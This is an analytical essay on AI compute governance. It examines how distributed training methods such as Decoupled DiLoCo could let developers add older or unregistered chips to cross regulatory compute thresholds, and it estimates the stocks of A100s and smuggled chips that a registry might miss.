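For the mixed-hardware experiment, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with eight learners, four on one type of TPU (Google's own AI chip) and four on another. The paper's text lists the two types as v5e and v5p, but the heading of its results lists v6e and v5p, as does Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The second pair is more likely, because Douillard presents the method as a way to mix chip generations, and the v5e and v5p are both from the fifth.

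The team adjusted the number of chips in each learner to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learners were then 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of artificial variation in speed to make the test harder. The team tried three ways of merging. "Useful time" in the table, which engineers call goodput, is the share of the cluster's time spent on productive training steps.

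| How the syncer merged | Useful time | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Waited for one learner, no window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Waited for one learner, with window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every learner left the chips idle 16 percent of the time. Not waiting kept every chip busy but produced a clearly worse model, mainly because the syncer usually had only one learner's work to merge. With the waiting window, the model was about as good as when the syncer waited for every learner, and the chips lost no time. Raising the chips' working time from 84 to 100 percent gets 19 percent more useful work from the same hardware.

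The window's lead in average text score, 55.3 to 54.4, means little. Most of it comes from one of the seven tests, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the score rose from 55.8 to 61.3. The team also compared three ways of dividing the model into fragments and judged them equally good, even though their average text scores varied by about as much, from 54.4 to 55.4.

The baseline run, which waited for all eight learners, has the same fourteen individual scores as an ordinary eight-learner run reported elsewhere in the paper. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to match exactly, so the team probably reused the ordinary run's scores. That is defensible, because waiting for every learner should produce much the same model whatever the learners' speeds. But it would mean that the comparison is with a run on uniform chips, and that the team trained only two models on mixed chips.

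### Spare chips and distant sites

The original DiLoCo could already use chips that became available during a run, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this more thoroughly. A new learner first waits for a fragment from the syncer, then requests a copy of the whole model and its training state from another learner, which keeps training while it sends the copy. The new learner stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them once the copy is complete. The other learners do not have to stop unless the transfer takes longer than 24 steps.

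The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, using four permanent learners and one to twelve extra learners that joined and left, simulating the use of chips that are idle at night. The extra learners were present for half of the total computation. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut the training time to 75 percent of the original, and quadrupling it cut the time to 62 percent, without lowering scores. With ordinary data parallelism, training took 2 percent longer with twice as many chips than with no extra chips, because the system had to stop to copy the model to the new chips and then average gradients over slow links.

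These times include no loss from coordination, so the team may have calculated them instead of measuring them. If half of the computation runs at twice the speed, the run should take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of the original time, and all the other reported times match the same arithmetic.

In another version of the experiment, the number of steps stayed the same and the extra learners added computation. With twelve extra learners for half of the steps, the run used 2.5 times as much compute as the four permanent learners would have used alone. The model's prediction error was 1.3 percent lower, but its text scores did not improve. This version is closer to a top-up, and a registry that listed only the permanent learners would have left out three-fifths of the computation. The team does not describe the extra learners as older chips, however. Its two experiments suggest that older chips could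 join a run midway, but it did not test that combination.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Douillard says the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. The run went about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same links. The team calls the second comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody would attempt ordinary training across the country without first arranging for more bandwidth. The team reported the run's speed but not the model's quality.

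Such slow links are enough because Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. In a simulation in the same paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight sites with one-second steps. Keeping the chips calculating 95 percent of the time required 198 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo required 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if the system compressed the changes to 4 bits per number.

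### How far the evidence reaches

Douillard writes that older hardware "can meaningfully accelerate AI training". The mixed-hardware experiment supports this at a very small scale. The formula for dense models puts the run's compute at 6 × 2 × 10^9 × 26 × 10^9, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This is about 1/30,000 of the European threshold and 1/3,000 of the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

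The method has a longer record on uniform chips. The team's largest run trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. In a separate comparison, the team's 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on vision, against 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. Covenant-72B, a much larger model that separate participants trained over the internet, used a related method. There is little sign that DiLoCo stops working as models grow, but nobody has shown that it works at those sizes with a mixture of chip generations.

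The speed gap in Google's experiment was also small. Before the artificial variation, the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18 percent, far less than an A100 trails an H100. This limitation is less serious than it looks, because the learners have to match in speed but the individual chips don't. A learner with about 3,200 A100s has the same peak speed as one with 1,000 H100s, so a developer with plenty of older chips could build learners that match its newer ones. A developer with only a few older chips could not, unless it also divided its newer chips into smaller learners, and adding learners makes it harder to maintain the model's quality. In the team's tests without failures, going from 8 learners to 16 left the text score unchanged but lowered the vision score from 37.6 to 33.6.

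Only much smaller experiments have tested very large differences in speed. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) used five workers that took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds per step, a tenfold range. The fastest worker supplied 58 percent of the updates. The two slowest supplied 12 percent between them, and on average the shared model had changed 14 to 17 times by the time their updates arrived.

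Their method compares each part of a late update with the direction in which the shared model is already moving, and shrinks the parts that point the other way. The final loss was 7.35, against 7.89 for a simpler method that also merged updates on arrival. But the model had only 15 million parameters, and a loss of 7.35 means it had barely learned to predict text. The experiment shows that very slow workers do not necessarily ruin a run, but it provides little evidence of how much they would contribute to a serious one.

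Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Every DiLoCo learner has to hold a full copy of the model and its training state, so a handful of older chips cannot form a learner for a large model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi et al., 2026) proposes that several small participants split one copy, each holding a few layers, while well-equipped clusters hold complete copies. The small participants compress the data they send one another so that ordinary internet links are enough.

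With half of the copies divided up like this and 87.5 percent compression, a 512-million-parameter model's loss rose modestly, from 2.73 to 2.82, or to 2.80 after some tuning. The researchers simulated the links and compared runs with the same number of steps, so they did not test chips of different speeds.

Separate learners avoid one difficulty of mixing chips inside a cluster. Because they exchange only parameters, an H100 learner could in principle keep using fast 8-bit arithmetic while an A100 learner used 16-bit, and learners could run different vendors' software. These are reasonable guesses, but Google's experiment used only one company's chips and software, so it did not test either.

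As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the mixed-generation run or a larger run of the same kind. There is larger-scale evidence for clusters of unequal chips, since Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four makes of chip, but their chips stayed in step and depended on good connections. For learners at separate sites, the case for large mixed runs rests on combining separate results: uniform chips at moderate scale, mixed chips at tiny scale, and distant sites with a 12-billion-parameter model. A company with Google's engineers could probably combine these methods. It is less clear that a small firm could, since *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports trouble with just one of the components.

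### Older chips in another building

With DiLoCo, the older chips could be in another city, in a data centre that predates the registry or that the developer never declared. Every chip in the registered building could still be where the registry places it. The syncer would not reveal the arrangement either, because it runs on ordinary processors that no chip registry covers.

A cluster definition that requires fast connections would also exclude sites joined by such a link. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used links at least 20 times slower than the minimum in the revoked Executive Order 14110, so its sites would not have counted as one cluster under the order.

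Training at several sites is not suspicious in itself. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre, and they expect limits on electricity supply to make this more common. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation controls all the sites, from decentralised training by a community with nobody in charge. A top-up from a second site would be distributed training. This helps a regulator somewhat, because a single company would be answerable for the whole run. But to put a ceiling on that company's training, the regulator would have to add up the company's chips at every site it owns or rents, including any it has not disclosed.

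## How few extra chips can carry a run over a threshold

The number of unregistered chips a developer needs depends mainly on how close its registered chips can get to the threshold on their own. A small addition is enough if they fall 5 percent short, but the developer has to double its capacity if they get only halfway.

### The size of the top-up

Let T be the threshold and m the share of it that the registered chips do not supply. The registered chips perform (1 − m)T operations, and the top-up has to perform the remaining mT. If both groups of chips run for the same time at the same utilisation, the work each group does is proportional to its peak speed, so

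unregistered capacity ÷ registered capacity = m ÷ (1 − m)

Older chips may join late or use less of their peak speed. The ratio must then be multiplied by the registered chips' utilisation times their running time, and divided by the same product for the unregistered chips. For example, chips that join halfway through a run need twice the capacity to contribute as much computation as if they had run from the start.

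The top-up is mT operations, whatever the size of the developer. The table shows the ratio for three shortfalls and the number of A100s that could make up each one in 90 days at 35 percent utilisation.

| Shortfall (m) | Top-up as a share of registered capacity | A100s at 10^24 FLOP | A100s at 10^25 FLOP | A100s at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 20% | 25% | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
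| 50% | 100% | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |

Making up the same percentage can therefore take a few racks of old servers or a large data centre. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, making up a 5 percent shortfall takes 59 A100s, which is more than anyone could lawfully hold unregistered. Inspectors would also be monitoring a developer training that close to the treaty limit, but not one close to the European or Californian threshold.

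### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 4,000 registered H100s and trains on them for 70 days at 40 percent utilisation. They perform

4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 70 × 86,400 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just over 4 × 10^23 FLOP short of the European threshold of 10^25. In the same 70 days, an A100 at 35 percent utilisation performs about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so about 650 of them would close the gap. Their combined peak speed equals that of about 205 H100s, or 5 percent of the registered capacity. A regulator could rule out a crossing by this developer only if it could detect 650 unregistered A100s alongside 4,000 registered H100s.

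A recent experiment suggests that 35 percent utilisation is slightly optimistic for older chips at another site. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s in five American data centres, with each chip holding one slice of the model and sending its results over the internet. The chips averaged 30.8 percent utilisation while training and sustained 38 percent for one six-hour period. They spent about 18 percent of the time exchanging weights, which lowers their overall average to about 25 percent. At that rate, the top-up would take about 900 A100s, or 7 percent of the registered capacity. Cruz expects that less frequent exchanges would recover most of the lost time.

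A top-up of this size would not be expensive for a firm that already owns 4,000 H100s. Rahman prices an A100 at $7,000 and adds about the same amount for servers and networking, so buying 650 would cost about $9 million. Renting them for 70 days at Cruz's rate of $1.25 an hour per chip would cost about $1.4 million, though the rental company would have a record of the customer.

But a gap this small is hard to detect even with a complete registry. The 4,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP on their own after 73 days, so getting the start of the run wrong by just over three days would throw off a regulator's estimate by about as much as missing 650 A100s. Assuming 40 percent utilisation when the true figure was 42 would have the same effect.

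The developer would also gain very little from a 5 percent top-up, because it could stop at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, stay lawfully below the threshold, and have nearly the same model. To train a much better model than its registered chips could, it would need a much larger top-up, which is easier to notice.

### Which developers are near the limit

A developer with 100,000 registered H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days at 40 percent utilisation, and 10^26 in about a month. The registry would already show that the developer had enough chips to cross either threshold, so adding unregistered chips would not hide that ability.

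Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, the largest known training run when the article appeared in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

Below some size, a developer could not reach the threshold in any run worth starting. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

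longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

The argument for a limit on run length is that a very long run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At the growth rates Rahman gives for the unregulated world, the limit is about 4.5 months. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 2,100 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, and reaching 10^26 takes about 21,000. A registry can therefore give some reassurance that a developer with 1,500 H100s will stay below the European threshold of 10^25, or that one with 15,000 will stay below the Californian threshold of 10^26. In these cases, adding unregistered chips could make the reassurance false.

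Slower progress makes the problem worse because longer training runs become worthwhile. Rahman estimates that runs of up to 740 days would be worthwhile if a treaty held back hardware, software and investment. About 400 H100s could then reach 10^25 FLOP, and far fewer extra chips could make up a given shortfall because they would have more than five times as long to do it.

Some developers outside the leading laboratories carry out training runs large enough to be relevant here, though still well below the European threshold. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run by the open-development project Marin that began in August 2026 and was due to last about three months. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes 6 × 23 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

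To reach the threshold in the same time, the project would need to add three times its existing capacity. The project also publishes its model design and training data as it goes, so a regulator could calculate the total compute without counting chips.

### The arithmetic of a safety margin

A regulator who knows that the registry is incomplete can start to investigate below the threshold. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin. If r is the most unregistered capacity that a developer could add unnoticed, as a share of its registered capacity, and all the chips run equally well, the margin has to be

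safety margin = r ÷ (1 + r)

as a share of the threshold. This is the top-up formula in reverse. If the regulator might miss 5 percent, it should investigate from about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the European rule. If it might miss 25 percent, it should start at 8 × 10^24, and if it might miss as much capacity as the developer has registered, at 5 × 10^24. A wider margin also brings more law-abiding developers under suspicion.

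A regulator's compute estimate can include a hidden margin if it assumes higher utilisation than the developer achieved. In the worked example, the developer reached 40 percent, but the European Commission's guidelines assume 50. At 50 percent, 4,000 H100s could perform up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 70 days. That is already above the threshold, so the regulator would have a reason to look more closely.

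A developer at 40 percent that keeps its ceiling just under the threshold could perform no more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its registered chips. It would then need a top-up of 25 percent, rather than 5, to cross the threshold. This protection disappears if the developer runs its chips more efficiently than expected, as some do. Guo and colleagues reported more than 50 percent for the best system in their tests of mixed clusters.

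A percentage margin works poorly when the regulator knows roughly how many unregistered chips there are but not who has them. Suppose one developer could assemble 1,000 unregistered H100-equivalents. In 4.5 months at 40 percent utilisation, these chips would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To cover that, the margin would have to be 47 percent of the European threshold but only 5 percent of the Californian one. Under the proposed treaty, no margin would help, because the unregistered chips alone would perform more than four times the computation the limit allows.

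### Operations performed and training gained

The legal thresholds count operations, but not all operations improve a model equally. A run spread over several sites wastes some of them. In Rahman's simulator, three factors between 0 and 1 represent this waste:

single-cluster equivalent = operations × merging factor × compression factor × copies factor

The result is the amount of computation that would have achieved as much in one well-connected cluster.

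The merging factor accounts for sites drifting apart while they train separately between merges, as in DiLoCo. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between merges and α is smaller for bigger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91. The compression factor accounts for errors from compressing updates before sites send them. Rahman sets it at 0.99 even for updates compressed 150-fold.

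The copies factor usually matters most. Each site trains its copy on different text and may improve it in a different way, so averaging the copies may lose some of the improvement. Rahman gives the example of two copies moving down parallel valleys, whose average could land on the hill between them. The factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is worse with more copies and smaller models. If the sites have to split a single copy, another factor accounts for errors in the partial results they exchange.

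The last adjustment is for overtraining. Each amount of computation has an ideal balance between model size and the amount of training text. Small sites cannot hold a large model, so a long run on them trains a model that is too small on too much text. In Rahman's simulated 10^25 FLOP run, the model trains on about seven times the ideal amount of text for its size, and the computation is worth only about 63 percent as much as it would be in a well-balanced run. Rahman concedes that this penalty is too harsh for mild overtraining. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to use.

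A mixed run can thus cross the legal line while gaining less capability than its total suggests. It can even lose some. If the registered chips stayed in one cluster, they would do (1 − m)T of useful training. If the developer adds a second site and reaches T operations, but only a fraction η of them is useful, it ends up with ηT. The top-up therefore improves the model only if

η > 1 − m

In Rahman's simulation for 10^24 FLOP, which has only two copies, η is about 0.80. At that value, adding the 650 A100s in the worked example would carry the run over 10^25 FLOP but produce a worse model than the H100s could have trained alone. The extra chips would improve the model only if the shortfall exceeded 20 percent and the top-up exceeded 25 percent of registered capacity.

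An η of 0.80 is probably too low for a top-up. Rahman's two copies have equal amounts of hardware and a slow link between them, while in a top-up one copy would do most of the computation. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent reproduction of the DiLoCo method, reports strong results with two or four copies. With eight, the method used computation less efficiently than ordinary training over fewer steps. Google's 9-billion-parameter test of Decoupled DiLoCo found almost no loss. If the developer put all the chips in one building and kept them synchronized, there would be no separate copies to drift apart, and the only loss would be the time spent coordinating unequal chips.

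### The cost of a wholly hidden run

Rahman published costs for the harder task of hiding an entire run in clusters too small to require registration under the proposed treaty. The simulation uses links of 100 megabits per second, about a third of the average American download speed, and allows the run to last up to 740 days.

The table gives the hardware cost and simulation results. Rahman's table does not include the number of operations performed, but that number can be calculated by dividing the single-cluster equivalent by the combined efficiency factor.

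| Threshold | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Single-cluster equivalent | After the overtraining penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman sizes the run so that its single-cluster equivalent reaches the threshold, but the law counts the operations actually performed. The $31 million run would perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, after about nine months and 2.7 times that number by the end of its two years. A developer who only wanted to cross the threshold in two years would need little more than a third of the hardware, for about $11 million. At 10^26 FLOP, however, more than nine-tenths of the operations would be wasted compared with a well-planned run in one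 cluster, so the model would be worse than its operation count suggests.

The cost jumps from $31 million to $3.8 billion mostly because the links are slow. At the cheaper runs' 40 percent utilisation, the chips in the $3.8 billion run could perform about 15 times as many operations in two years as they do in the simulation. They presumably spend most of their time waiting for data. In Rahman's figures for 10^25 FLOP, raising the link speed to 1 gigabit per second cuts the cost from $31 million to $13 million, while lowering it to 10 megabits per second increases the cost to $2.8 billion.

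Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reran the simulator with links of 1 gigabit per second, corrected its search for the best arrangement, and narrowed the penalty for having many copies. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needed between 124 and 298 sites, depending on the limits on memory and communication, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's analysis. At Rahman's prices, 298 sites would cost about $240 million. The two results are not directly comparable, because Parshall's links are ten times as fast, but they show that the $3.8 billion cost is not a reliable barrier. For comparison with Parshall's links, the data centres in the Orion-100B run had median speeds of 856 megabits per second for uploads and 1,322 for downloads.

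Parshall finds that splitting a run across sites makes only a trivial difference to the total computation required, unless the run has many sites, little memory and slow links. If that is right, a developer with two or three well-connected sites would lose little useful training by splitting a run, and the legal count of its computation would be a fair measure of the training it had gained.

None of these simulations includes a top-up. Each uses one type of chip throughout, and mixing types would not help in the cases they model, since a developer who has to buy every chip in secret can buy the most suitable type. A developer with registered H100s and access to some old A100s is instead choosing whether to combine them. Rahman's warning about that case rests on argument, supported by separate experiments showing that mixed hardware can work.

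### Covenant-72B and the limits of the evidence

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but some simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of Rahman's research, also notes that the simulator extrapolates to scales that nobody has attempted. The best test of the simulator so far is Covenant-72B, the largest published run with a DiLoCo method. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the European threshold and just under half the limit in the proposed treaty. That is also slightly more than the shortfall in the worked example, so separate sites working together have already supplied about as much computation as that top-up would need.

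In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200s, a recent and powerful Nvidia chip, could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 contributing in each round. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps, and then exchanged their updates. A scoring program tested the updates on small samples of text and chose up to 20 to merge.

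The exchange took 70 seconds, even though the links were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The exchange was this short because each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Each participant also recorded what it had left out and added that to later updates, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

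The finished model was roughly as good as two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6, against 84.3 for Llama 2 and 82.9 for K2. It beat Llama 2 on two of seven tests and K2 on three.

Rahman takes these results as support for the simulator, since Covenant-72B trained on just over half as many tokens as Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training text could explain much of the improvement. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. They also report that training began to stall late in the run, and that reducing the size of the merged updates fixed this.

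Covenant-72B provides good evidence that 20 or so copies can train a large model over ordinary internet connections, but almost none about older chips, because its hardware requirement excluded them. Every participant also trained for the same 20 minutes, so the run did not test how to merge the work of fast and slow groups. Orion-100B did use older chips, all of them A100s. Cruz calls it the largest distributed run over the open internet, which is true by parameter count, but it stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total.

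Rahman considers the exact figures very uncertain at 10^26 FLOP and above. Under the pessimistic assumptions about splitting a copy of the model among eight groups of sites, a run with 2,000 sites would achieve about half as much useful training as in the main estimate. The overtraining penalty could be too high or too low, because its formula was fitted to runs of no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repeating any, which nobody working from the open web had yet managed.

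These uncertainties matter less for a top-up, which might involve two or three copies instead of thousands. The number of operations is also much easier to predict than their effect on the model, because it depends only on the chips' speed, utilisation and running time. The main unknown is how well a model of commercial size would train on a few large groups of new chips and one small group of old ones. Cruz lists a mixed fleet that includes older chips as the Orion project's next step, so there may soon be a public test.

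## How much older and untracked hardware exists

The developer in the worked example needed about 650 unregistered A100s to cross the European threshold. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 896,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, so the developer would need roughly one in every 1,400. Smuggled chips are also untracked, and most of the AI chips now in use could be too, depending on when a registry starts.

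### Counting the A100s

Nvidia rarely publishes unit sales. Epoch AI estimates them by dividing the company's quarterly AI chip revenue among the models, based on what managers told investors, and then dividing each model's share by its estimated price. For the A100, that price was $10,000 to $15,000. Adding up the low and high ends of the quarterly estimates gives a range of 0.69 to 1.16 million A100s for the two years.

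The method seems to work fairly well for later chips. It gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) sold by October 2025, and 2.5 million of their successors, the Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive put the two figures at 4 million and 3 million.

The 896,000 A100s are together about as fast as 282,000 H100s. Nvidia also sold about 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. These figures leave out the A100's first year and a half of sales, because Nvidia began shipping it in June 2020 and Epoch AI's sales table starts in 2022.

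An older series from Epoch AI goes back further, though it tracks whole generations of Nvidia chips instead of single models. At the end of 2021, the A100's generation had a combined speed of 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 700,000 A100s. By the end of 2024 it had reached 8.2 × 10^20, equal to about 2.6 million A100s. The 2021 stock plus later sales comes to only about 1.7 million. Less powerful chips of the same generation may explain some of the gap. A regulator would not know the number of A100-class chips to within a factor of two, and would still have to find out who owns them.

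Both counts also omit some usable hardware. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, which some AI developers use, and treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero.

### Large against a threshold, small against the largest runs

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million were probably running, since new chips can take three to six months to install. A100s from 2022 and 2023 made up 1.4 percent of the total sold.

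The A100s' share has fallen since. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total will be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the A100s' share will be about 0.6 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip designer Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is seven times the capacity of all those A100s.

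The legal thresholds have not grown with the industry. At 35 percent utilisation, the 896,000 A100s together could perform

895,539 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP per day

They would reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, the EU's threshold in a little over a day, and California's in about 12 days.

Today's largest training runs are much bigger than that. The highest estimate reported by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All the A100s together would need 111 days to match it. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so there may have been larger runs.

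One percent of the A100s sold in those two years, or about 9,000 chips, could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 118 days without any registered chips. That is within the 4.5 months that Rahman's formula gives as the longest sensible run. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 4.5 months would take nearly 9 percent of those A100s, which would be very hard for one developer to gather unnoticed. The supply of A100s is therefore no real obstacle to crossing the European threshold, but it is a serious one for a developer who wants to get most of 10^26 FLOP from them.

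### "Older" depends on the starting date

Older chips here are any sold before tracking began, such as the A100. The table shows how much capacity a registry would miss if it covered only new sales. The first two totals are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the third is Epoch AI's published total, and the fourth is projected from Li's growth rate. All four totals include retired chips.

| Registry covers chips sold from | Capacity already sold (H100-equivalents) | Share made up of A100s | Newest Nvidia chips left out |
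|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.6 million (Nvidia and Google only) | 18% | H100 |
| January 2025 | 6.9 million | 4% | first B200s |
| January 2026 | about 20 million | 1.4% | B300 |
| January 2027 | about 50 million | 0.6% | first Rubin chips |

If the registry covered only chips sold from 2027, today's best hardware would be untracked. The H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 are equivalent to about 10.7 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under seven hours and reach the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in less than three days. These chips would also be easier to use in a top-up, because they are closer in speed and memory to the newest ones and most of them support 8-bit arithmetic.

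Delaying tracking by one year more than doubles the untracked stock. Epoch AI's sales data imply that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, and at that rate each year's sales are 2.3 times those of all earlier years combined. Growth has slowed since the 2023 boom. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Even at this lower rate, each year adds about 1.5 times as much capacity as all earlier years combined.

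The same growth shrinks any untracked stock as a share of the total. The A100's generation provided 87 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2022 but 21 percent two years later. If a registry had started in January 2024, the chips it missed would now be about 3 percent of world capacity. If a registry starts in 2027, the share it misses might not fall that low until the early 2030s.

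A developer needs the same number of A100s to perform 10^25 FLOP however many newer chips exist. The old chips' small share of the world's supply is therefore reassuring only if the European Commission raises its threshold. Otherwise, developers could use the old chips to help cross it until the chips stop working.

### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling creates a second pool of unregistered chips, and starting the registry earlier would not remove it. Even a registry that covered every sale would list a smuggled chip under the wrong owner or in the wrong country.

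The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites an estimate suggesting that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner compares their combined capacity to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers.

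The number matches Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The median computing power is 663,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than twice that of the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 and would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI reached this estimate from two directions. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 157,000. Two cases account for more than four-fifths of these:

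- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found about 86,000.

Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI therefore reduced the reported total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

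In its second method, which starts from the buyers' side, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the number of grey-market sellers in China in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who import chips themselves, it arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It then blended the results of the two methods to get its final estimate.

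The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about activity nobody has observed. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviewed, compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent is hidden. If all 157,000 alleged chips reached China, the total would be 314,000 with 50 percent hidden and 1.57 million with 90 percent hidden.

The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's ranges, but they provide less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk's builds on the Center's and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on the same work.

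Smuggled chips are also newer than the A100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of that many H100s would have about the same capacity as the 650 A100s in the worked example.

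However, most of this hardware is useful only to developers who can use chips in China. It matters for a treaty that includes China and for Chinese developers who offer models in Europe, but it would not help a Californian start-up that is short of chips. The stock may also be growing more slowly now, because American authorities have broken up several large smuggling operations and loosened some of the export rules.

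China also has Huawei AI chips, which are neither old nor smuggled but would all be missing from a registry that relied on American companies' sales records. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei add up to about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, equal to about 700,000 H100s, though Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges too literally.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could therefore account for most existing chips by getting records from these five companies.

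Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google bought about 2.4 million of its own older TPU v5e chips between late 2022 and early 2025. Together they have the capacity of about 470,000 H100s, more than all the A100s in the sales table. But Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs until 2026, so it should know where nearly all of them are.

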